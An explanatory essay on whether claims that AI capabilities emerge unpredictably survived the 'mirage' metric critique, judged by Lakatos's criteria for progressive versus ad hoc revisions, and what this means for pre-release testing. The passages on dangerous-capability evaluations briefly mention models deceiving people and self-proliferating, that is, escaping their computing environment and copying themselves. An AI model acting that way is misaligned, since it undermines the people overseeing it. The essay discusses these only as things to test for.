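# Was the Restated Claim That AI Capabilities Are Unpredictable Progressive or Ad Hoc?

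## Why unpredictable capabilities became a reason to test models before release

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at AI companies, universities and policy institutes argued for it partly on the ground that large models gain specific abilities at sizes nobody could predict from smaller models (the capability-unpredictability claim). In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University attributed the apparent jumps to the way researchers had scored the models, and authors who favoured testing then restated the claim. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos distinguished two ways of revising a theory that faces such a challenge. A progressive revision predicts something new, and some of its new predictions come true, while an ad hoc revision only removes the difficulty.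 Judging the restated claims by that standard requires knowing what researchers originally claimed and why advocates of testing cared about it.

### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The training loss measures how poor the model's predictions are. It is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 1/100.

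Loss falls regularly with scale. If C is the computation a developer spends on training, the loss L roughly follows a power law, L = a·C^(−b), with constants a and b that researchers fit to the data. Each doubling of C therefore shrinks the loss by the same factor, and the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of training text, provided that all three grow together. A developer can fit the line to results from small, cheap models and use it to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it.

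Users care more about whether a model can translate, write code or do arithmetic than about its loss, and in 2022 these abilities looked harder to predict. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew the distinction that shaped the debate. They accepted that lower loss goes along with better performance on many tasks *on average*, but denied that this lets anyone predict performance on a particular task. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change fast while overall performance changes slowly.

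Arithmetic was the standard example. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, came in a range of sizes. Ganguli and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the answers right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. Plotted against size, accuracy stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. But the climb rests on few data points, because OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and most of the rise falls in that thirteen-fold gap. The paper gives two other examples. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam (where guessing gives 25%) at sizes below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google programming models showed a much smaller gain, from 6% to 13% of problems solved when model size doubled.

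Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, presented a more general form of the idea in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He borrowed it from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. Steinhardt expected machine learning to keep producing such changes as systems grew.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) supplied the definition that most later writers used: an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper, written mostly by Google researchers, surveyed dozens of cases from earlier work. Typically, performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. For three-digit addition and subtraction in the GPT-3 family, the rise came at about 2·10^22 floating-point operations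 of training computation, which corresponds to the 13-billion-parameter model. For sums with four or five digits, it came only with the 175-billion-parameter model. LaMDA, a Google model family, showed a similar jump in arithmetic, but only at 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability. They list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, and suggest better training data as one likely reason.

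### Sharp, unforeseeable, or merely unmeasured

The word "emergent" covers three different ideas, and much of the later argument depends on which one a writer means. Sharpness means that performance rises steeply with scale. Unpredictability means that nobody can forecast from smaller models at what scale the rise will start. Ignorance means that nobody has yet measured what an existing model can do.

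Abrupt changes can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature, and gradual ones can begin at a point nobody foresaw. Steinhardt's own examples of emergence included gradual changes, such as the division of labour in growing societies, as well as abrupt ones, such as the onset of a nuclear reaction in densely packed uranium. A capability can also remain unknown whether it develops abruptly or gradually.

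Wei and colleagues' definition includes none of the three. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the definition leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability, although the paper plainly relies on both. The paper infers unpredictability from the definition, reasoning that if an ability is absent in small models, extending their scores cannot predict it. This is true, because a line through a row of zeros predicts another zero, but it shows only that one way of forecasting fails. Some other measurement on the small models might have given a warning.

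Wei and colleagues had looked into this themselves. For six tasks with emergent curves, they measured the loss on the correct answers instead of the usual scores, and found that it improved even among models whose scores were still flat. They also warned that a score which counts only exact matches might "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", which the critics of 2023 made their central argument. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because similar jumps appeared on classification tasks, and they reported that they could not use the loss to predict where a score would begin to rise sharply.

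The best evidence that AI capabilities can surprise experts is a diagnosis they made beforehand that turned out to be wrong. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested a different design, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters with much the same kind of design as GPT-3. Most of the other evidence from 2022 consists of curves that researchers drew after the large models existed. These curves can establish that performance rose sharply with scale, but they are rather weak evidence that forecasting was impossible.

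Separate evidence supported the claim that developers can be unaware of what their models can already do. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida dataset and asked which of them would reoffend. They chose this task because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and it reproduced part of that tool's racial bias. Nobody had trained the model for the task, and its ability had gone unnoticed because nobody had tested for it.

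Techniques that researchers discover after training also make a model's capabilities harder to predict. GPT-3 was many months old before anyone showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance considerably. CSET adds that testing is slow (one trial of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological attacks came almost a year after the model's release) and that a test can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

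### From the claim to the case for testing

Ganguli and colleagues recommended from the start that developers improve their "red teaming", a term from computer security for deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to find harms before deployment. They also wanted tools that search for new capabilities, since a fixed test covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Their impression, which they called anecdotal, was that abilities jump in a minority of tasks but that such jumps are not especially rare.

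In the series of posts *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt argued against waiting for failures to appear, because some will have no precedent in existing systems and may appear too quickly for waiting to be safe. He also wrote that well-chosen experiments on current systems reveal a lot about future ones, so he thought some forecasting was possible.

By 2023 the claim had become a starting point of the argument for testing models. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) open *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by writing that general-purpose systems have tended to show "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities", including harmful ones that their developers did not intend, and they cite Ganguli and colleagues for this. They conclude that developers and regulators must be able to identify such capabilities. They later cite Wei and colleagues for the statement that developers often fail to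 foresee what frontier models can do. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that shares seven authors with Shevlane and colleagues' paper, makes the argument most directly. It lists three regulatory difficulties, starting with the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem." It says that improvements in AI can be unpredictable and are often hard to understand without intensive testing, and immediately concludes that regulation may fail to protect the public from severe risks if it does not require sufficient testing before deployment. As evidence, it cites sudden improvements in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It acknowledges that the phenomenon is "debated" and replies in an appendix.

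The following argument is a rough reconstruction from the two papers, neither of which sets it out in premises. Larger models will have abilities that smaller ones lack. Developers cannot reliably tell in advance which abilities these will be, and some could enable severe harm. A developer who releases a model without testing it may therefore unknowingly release a dangerous ability, and the harm may be hard to reverse once the model is in wide use. So someone should test each new frontier model before release.

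The second step includes the claim that capabilities are unpredictable, which Anderljung and colleagues use both to justify the tests and to help decide which models the rules should cover. Because nobody can say which model will be dangerous, they consider it prudent to assume that the next generation of leading models *could* be. They suggest a very large amount of training computation as an initial marker for these models, which a footnote estimates at 10^26 operations. If developers could predict dangerous abilities the way they predict loss, a regulator might cover fewer models.

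The same pages mix unpredictability with ignorance about what finished models can do. After discussing sudden jumps in capability, Anderljung and colleagues explain that a finished model's abilities are hard to know because there are too many possible tasks to test them all, customers can train the model further on their own data, and users find new prompts and connect new tools. The shorter summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, puts both under one heading too. It acknowledges that some of the white paper's authors worked for companies building these models, and calls suspicion for that reason "healthy".

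### What a dangerous-capability evaluation consists of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues define severe harm with examples such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguish this kind of evaluation from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyberattack, deception, persuasion, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its computing environment and run copies of itself or other AI systems.

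An evaluator begins with a threat model, an account of how harm could come about, and builds tasks that stand in for the steps. Some tasks run automatically, while others need human judges or conversation partners. "Make-me-say", a game from Google DeepMind, measures manipulation by having the model try to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a word fixed in advance. The evaluator also has to draw out what the model can do through careful prompting or further training, a process called elicitation, because a model may otherwise do badly on a task it is capable of. Shevlane and colleagues recommend tasks over a wide range of difficulty, so that testers can see a model approaching a dangerous level of capability before it gets there.

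The result should then inform the decision about whether and how to release the model. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The developer might then add safeguards, restrict access or hold back the release.

Models can also be tested at stages other than release. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, lists checkpoints during training and monitoring after deployment. Shevlane and colleagues would start before training, by studying weaker models and trying to forecast the results of a planned run. The claim that capabilities are unpredictable weakens the case for this early step, because if some abilities appear only at greater scale, tests on smaller models may miss them. Shevlane and colleagues list emergence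 among the limitations of their proposal.

### From the first papers to company policies

The idea went from observation to policy in less than two years. Steinhardt published his post on 11 January 2022, Ganguli and colleagues followed in February, and Wei and colleagues published their survey later that year. ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues cited those tests as early examples of the kind of testing they proposed, and the first version of Anderljung and colleagues' white paper came out in July. The British government took up the idea the same year under the name "responsible capability scaling".

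By late 2023, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy and the evaluation organisation METR had published its own framework. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of AI agents' willingness to assist with harmful tasks, reports that both set criteria for deciding when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have been possible without it.

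## The critique that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric

Rylan Schaeffer was a second-year graduate student when he noticed, at a lecture on emergent abilities, that many of the examples seemed to depend on a few particular ways of scoring models. The metric critique began there, according to *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed the idea into a mathematical model and tested it on GPT-3, published benchmark results and vision models. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's interview with Miranda, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

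Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that abilities change both sharply and unpredictably with scale. They argue that models improve gradually, and that the metrics researchers chose make this improvement look like a jump. Wei and colleagues had considered the choice of metric a partial explanation at best, but Schaeffer and colleagues think it is "likely wholly responsible" for the cases that others had reported.

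### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument assumes a scaling law in which the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, increases across a family of models, for example as a power law, a·N^(−b). Since the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, p = exp(−loss). As the models grow, the loss shrinks towards 0 and p rises gradually towards 1.

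Most answers are longer than one token. Suppose that an answer has L tokens (L now stands for length, not loss) and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so its expected value is

exact match ≈ p^L.

Token edit distance counts how many tokens someone would have to replace, add or delete to correct the answer. Leaving additions and deletions aside, each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so

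expected edit distance ≈ L·(1 − p).

Edit distance therefore falls linearly as p rises. Exact match stays close to zero over much of the range, then climbs steeply. With longer answers, the climb comes later and is steeper. These are the numbers for a ten-token answer:

| Chance of getting one token right | Loss per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected errors in ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
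| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its average number of errors in a ten-token answer falls from five to two, but it still gets about nine answers in ten wrong. Raising accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only another 1.5 errors per answer but adds almost 50 percentage points to the exact-match score.

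Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model in the table would average 0.1 correct answers and has a 91% chance of getting none right. It would then score 0% and appear unable to do the task at all. Scores on a test can only change in steps of one divided by the number of questions, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. The test would need about 1,000 questions for this model to average one correct answer, and about 3,000 for it to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

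Gaps between model sizes also make improvement look sudden. Suppose each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss (real scaling laws are much flatter). If p starts at 0.5, exact match on ten tokens would rise from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%, which is fast but hardly sudden. A developer who had trained only the smallest and largest of these five models would see a jump from 0.1% to 65%.

A threshold can produce a jump even when the answer is short. Multiple-choice tests usually give a point if the model assigns more probability to the correct option than to any other. On a two-option question, a model whose probability for the correct option rises from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from zero points to one. The Brier score, here the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, improves only from about 0.30 to 0.20.

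Schaeffer and colleagues use deliberately crude mathematics. They acknowledge that errors are not independent and that the error rate varies across tokens, and they describe one step in the appendix as an approximation "that would make most mathematicians cry". They rely on the mathematics because the resulting curves look like the published ones, so their argument depends mainly on the experiments.

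### The same answers under different scores

If the explanation is right, rescoring the same answers should remove the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two worked examples and then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores followed the familiar pattern, staying flat and then rising steeply as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

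The explanation also implies that the small models' true accuracy was above zero even where they scored zero. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

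The non-zero scores matter more to the 2022 argument than the edit-distance curves do. Wei and colleagues had reasoned that if small models lack an ability, nobody can extrapolate it from their scores. But if small models have the ability and succeed only once in several hundred attempts, forecasters can extrapolate from those successes. The tests had been too small to measure such a low success rate, and researchers can make them larger.

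In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci find these plots unconvincing. They point out that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the claimed match between theory and data was judged by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. They also object that the plots with larger test sets switch to a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

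The objection about the axis is correct about sharpness, because exact match does rise steeply in these models whichever axis is used. However, the logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking the theory, because the logarithm of p^L is L·log p, which should change smoothly if p does. Berti and colleagues have shown that exact match still rises steeply, which the formula predicts anyway, but not that the rise could not have been predicted from the small models' results.

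Another objection is that edit distance measures the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one token away from the correct answer but off by 7,000, so a falling edit distance may reflect better-looking answers more than better arithmetic. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is also about whether a score reflects mastery of the task. This objection weakens the claim that small models were already "doing arithmetic" to some degree. It matters less for forecasting, since a poor measure of an ability can still help predict it if the two are reliably connected.

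### Benchmark results and vision models

Other companies had not opened their models to outside researchers, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that often scores the same task with several metrics. They argued that if abilities really appeared suddenly, a model family that jumped on a task should do so under every reasonable metric, but if the jumps came from the choice of metric, they should cluster under a few metrics.

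To look for jumps automatically, they used an "emergence score" from the BIG-Bench project. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next, so flat results followed by a sudden jump give a high score. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any possible emergence. Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also examined a list of cases annotated by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 survey. Those cases appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

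Berti and colleagues consider the cut-off of 100 for the emergence score too strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would give an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. A lower cut-off might well include more metrics. But the hand-annotated list does not depend on the cut-off and leads to nearly the same result. The 92% is harder to interpret, because it depends partly on how many tasks use each metric. If most tasks in the benchmark use exact match or multiple choice, most jumps will appear under those two metrics whatever causes them.

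Comparing metrics on a single task avoids this difficulty. BIG-Bench includes the outputs of Google's LaMDA family, and Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grade. When they used the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. This is good evidence for those tasks, but there were only four, and Berti and colleagues note that one showed no jump under the original metric either.

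*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also argues that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Lower scores are better. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option a quarter gets 0.75, even though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth Brier curve can therefore include a stretch in which a model is only learning to be less confident.

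Wei and colleagues had already reported evidence that seems to contradict the critique. They used metrics that give partial credit for near misses to score three BIG-Bench tasks that require the model to write out an answer, and the jump remained under every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that one of these metrics, ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlap with one or more reference answers, still changes sharply with small changes in the error rate. In their simulations, it drops steeply when the per-token error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.1. Partial credit alone therefore does not make a metric suitable for the test, because the expected score has to change roughly in proportion to the error rate.

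This reply is legitimate because the proportionality condition follows from the mathematics, not from the result on any particular task. It would be less convincing if defenders of the critique called a metric "sharp" each time it showed a jump. They can avoid this by simulating the metric first, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for ROUGE-L-Sum.

In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt abilities in them. One experiment used small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed threshold, and for some thresholds this share stayed flat before rising sharply. They obtained similar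 curves by counting a network as successful only if it classified several handwritten digits or characters correctly in a row. With digits, the effect was strongest when they tested only a few network sizes.

The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump in a system that improves smoothly, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language model. The rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs are the relevant evidence on that question.

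Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that, with so many curves to look at, some will resemble a jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper puts the total at about a million). Researchers who publish the most striking curves will overstate how common jumps are.

Rescoring has since become standard advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says to check the metric first in any claim of emergence. It also recommends separating easy from hard questions, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. This advice leaves open that some claims will pass all these checks, which would strengthen them.

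### What a smooth curve in hindsight leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues repeatedly describe the rescored curves as "smooth, continuous, predictable". Their experiments support "smooth" and "continuous" better than "predictable", because they compared the scores of GPT-3 models that already existed and did not use the small models to predict a larger model's score before measuring it. They did make and confirm predictions about metrics, for instance that changing the score would remove the jump. Those results support their explanation, but none of the predictions was about what a model that had not yet been trained would be able to do.

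The scaling law describes average loss over all kinds of text, but the calculation requires the probability of a correct token on one particular task. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out this gap. The arithmetic results suggest that the regularity carried over for two tasks in one model family, but they do not show that it does so generally.

Even a good forecast of p can give a poor forecast of exact match, because the steepness that makes exact match look sudden also magnifies small errors in p. Suppose a forecaster expects p = 0.85 and the new model turns out to have p = 0.9. On ten-token answers, the exact-match forecast is 20% and the result is 35%, which may be tolerable. On fifty-token answers, the forecast is 0.03% and the result is 0.5%, an error by a factor of 17.

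A developer who knows only a model's edit distance also cannot tell how many questions it will answer perfectly, because accuracy can vary between questions. A model might get each token right with probability 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half. It would average 2.75 errors per ten-token answer, the same as a model with probability 0.725 on every question. But the first model would answer 30% of the questions perfectly, and the second only 4%. Schaeffer returned to the problem of forecasting such scores in 2024, with other co-authors.

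Some later evidence suggests that metrics do not explain every jump. Berti and colleagues' survey reports that Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found abrupt improvements on two broad multiple-choice exams when they used continuous metrics, including the Brier score, which Berti and colleagues distrust. However, Du and colleagues plotted performance against training loss instead of model size, so these are not the same kind of jump that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. Gu and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. As model size increased, they found sharp transitions in how much the models learned about the biographies, and these transitions appeared in the loss itself, which is supposed to change smoothly.

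Zhao and colleagues (2026), whom Berti and colleagues cover in a later revision of the survey, report what may be the most awkward result for both sides. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that did not. The chance that a run would learn the task rose smoothly with size. In related experiments on language data, the split remained visible under a continuous score. The experiments used only small models, but if large models behave the same way, performance improves smoothly only when averaged over many training runs, and a developer who trains only one model could know its chance of success but not whether it would succeed.

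Conversely, performance can be hard to predict even when it shows no sudden jumps. According to the survey, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found none of the sharp transitions that Wei and colleagues had described. But above a certain size, which varied with the benchmark, further gains became hard to predict, and on some tests performance declined. The models differed in design and training data, which probably explains some of the irregularity, but a developer comparing its next model with its competitors' models faces the same variation.

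Schaeffer and colleagues say in their discussion that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, and that their criticism applies only to cases already claimed. They also recommend choosing task and metric separately, collecting enough test data, controlling for multiple comparisons, and publishing models and outputs so that others can check them.

### From smooth curves to the prediction that danger will be foreseeable

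Schaeffer drew a larger conclusion in the Stanford article, published in May 2023, than in the paper. An open letter had recently called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of their unpredictable, emergent capabilities. Schaeffer said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Stanford HAI went further and told readers that they need not worry about stumbling onto it.

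The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) applies the same reasoning to specific harmful abilities in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter in *The Batch*, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI. He compares exact match to a combination lock with ten digits. If the chance of getting each digit right rises gradually, so does the number of correct digits, but the chance of opening the lock appears to leap. He infers that AI's capacity for deception and other harmful uses will also grow gradually, and that people will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance."

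This is a separate prediction, and it can fail even if everything in the paper is correct. The prediction is that before any model acquires a dangerous ability, measurements on weaker models will show the ability approaching, early enough for people to respond. The clearest evidence against it would be a dangerous ability that surprised developers who had been tracking suitable continuous scores on weaker models. A surprise that came because nobody had been tracking anything would not count against the critique's mathematics, but it would still mean that people had not seen the danger coming.

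The prediction requires several things the experiments do not supply. Someone has to think of the dangerous ability beforehand and find a continuous score for it. This is easy for addition, because the correct answer is known and short, but it is much less obvious what the equivalent of "number of correct digits" would be for deceiving a person or breaking into a computer network. Developers must also train and test models at close enough intervals. Even if the curve is smooth, they may get no warning when the next model is thirteen times larger than the last, as GPT-3 was.

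Ng's historical examples are of limited help here. He writes that AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public even though Go programs had been improving gradually for years. Gradual progress can therefore still surprise the public, which is roughly what someone worried about dangerous abilities would fear. Ng might reply that specialists following the programs were better informed than the public. His prediction that people will have enough time also assumes that developers keep red-teaming and monitoring their systems for dangerous abilities.

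A separate critique, by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath, led to an even more reassuring forecast. It attributed emergent abilities to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks. They changed the prompts, and therefore the models' answers, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored the same answers. According to Berti and colleagues, when the prompt contained no examples, emergent abilities disappeared on all but two tasks, which depended on memory and grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that larger models had become better at using examples and had not acquired separate new reasoning abilities.

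The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), which announced the study, called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and said they were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. One of the researchers, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, said that regulating them because of perceived existential threats would be premature. His co-author Iryna Gurevych was more careful, saying in TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills linked to particular threats.

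The forecast about reasoning was soon outdated. Berti and colleagues question whether the findings still apply to newer models, citing OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before it answers and scored 87.7% on a test of graduate-level science questions. The experiments may well have described the older models correctly, but the conclusion about safety does not follow even for those models. If an ability appears only when the prompt contains suitable examples, a developer who has not tried such examples can easily miss it, and a user may find it after release.

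## How to tell a progressive revision from an ad hoc one

Defenders of a criticised claim can almost always find a way to revise it and keep it, and their critics will usually call the revision an excuse. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a standard for judging such revisions that did not depend on taste or on who argued most forcefully. He set it out in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970).

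Lakatos's essay responds to a problem in Karl Popper's philosophy of science. On a simple reading of Popper, honest scientists state in advance which result would make them give up a theory, and then give it up if that result occurs. Lakatos thought that good scientists often broke this rule and were right to. A theory yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work, the starting conditions are as stated, and nothing else interferes. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Lakatos therefore looked at how scientists changed a theory after a failure. Rubin (2025) compares the two philosophies in light of the replication crisis, in which many published results did not recur when other researchers repeated the studies. Rubin notes a drawback of Lakatos's approach, that theories about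 causes are no longer logically refutable.

### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos judged research programmes, by which he meant series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. Researchers in a programme have decided not to give up the hard core, which for Newton's followers was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, they change the protective belt, which contains all the other assumptions they need to make predictions, such as how their instruments work or how many planets there are. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic.

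The positive heuristic is a plan, often only half spelt out, for improving the protective belt. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. This broke his third law, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, made them spin and let the planets pull on one another. No conflicting observation forced the early steps. Lakatos argues that Newton must have known his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so the failure of any one model mattered little.

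Members of a programme may protect the core only while the belt keeps leading to discoveries. If the discoveries stop, they might have to abandon the core too.

### Neptune and Vulcan

A change to the belt is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something that the old one gave no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if observers confirm some of this new content. The new version must also keep whatever the old one got right. Lakatos called a change progressive if it was both theoretically and empirically progressive, and degenerating if it was not. He expected every change to add content but allowed confirmations to be occasional.

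The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice explained a planet's unexpected orbit by proposing unseen bodies, but only the first proposal was confirmed. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory placed it. Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting by about 38 arcseconds a century more than the theory allowed (the modern figure is 43, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He proposed one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing such a planet, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan, but astronomers searched for decades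 without confirming it.

Le Verrier's two hypotheses were both theoretically progressive when he published them, because each predicted something new and where to find it. Only telescope observations could show which was also empirically progressive. Lakatos points out that logical analysis can establish at once whether a revision adds content, but confirmation "may take an indefinite time", so any verdict on empirical progress needs to include the date it was made.

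The failed searches did not lead astronomers to reject Newton's theory either. They listed Mercury's orbit among the unsolved problems until Einstein's theory of 1915 gave the right figure. In Lakatos's account, the anomaly became a refutation only then. He held that scientists should reject a theory only when they have a better one that explains the old theory's successes and has some confirmed predictions of its own.

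### Three ways of being ad hoc

Lakatos distinguished three senses of "ad hoc". A revision is ad hoc in the first sense if it has no new content. His example was Galileo's claim that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing new compared with the theories Galileo wanted to improve. Lakatos also mentioned Molière's doctors, who explain that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

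The Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc in the second sense, because it made new predictions but observers confirmed none of them. Lakatos's own example is a theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published in 1924. Its new predictions all failed.

The third sense of "ad hoc" covers patches that do not come from the programme's own plan of research. Without it, a defender could attach any unrelated but correct prediction to a failing theory, and the combination would count as progress. Lakatos required a closer connection than merely joining the two with "and", though he admitted that this brought back a little of the judgement about simplicity he had hoped to avoid.

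One of his cases seems to fit this third sense best, although he calls it only "sadly ad hoc". Bohr's theory of molecules implied that certain spectral lines would lie at frequencies proportional to (m+1)² − m², which gives 1, 3, 5 and so on for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The measurements disagreed, so Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m+1). The expression became (m+1)(m+2) − m(m+1), which gives 2, 4, 6 and fitted the data. Nothing in Bohr's picture of the atom had suggested the new term, but it was right, and wave mechanics later explained it. So "ad hoc" describes how well scientists have supported a revision at a given time, and an ad hoc revision can still be true.

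### Which predictions count as new

A prediction can be new because nobody has yet observed what it predicts, but Lakatos also required it to be improbable given what people already knew. Someone who has seen a white swan and concludes that all swans are white can predict that the next swan will be white, but that would not be a discovery. Similarly, another steep exact-match curve would add little to the dozens that Wei and colleagues had collected by 2022.

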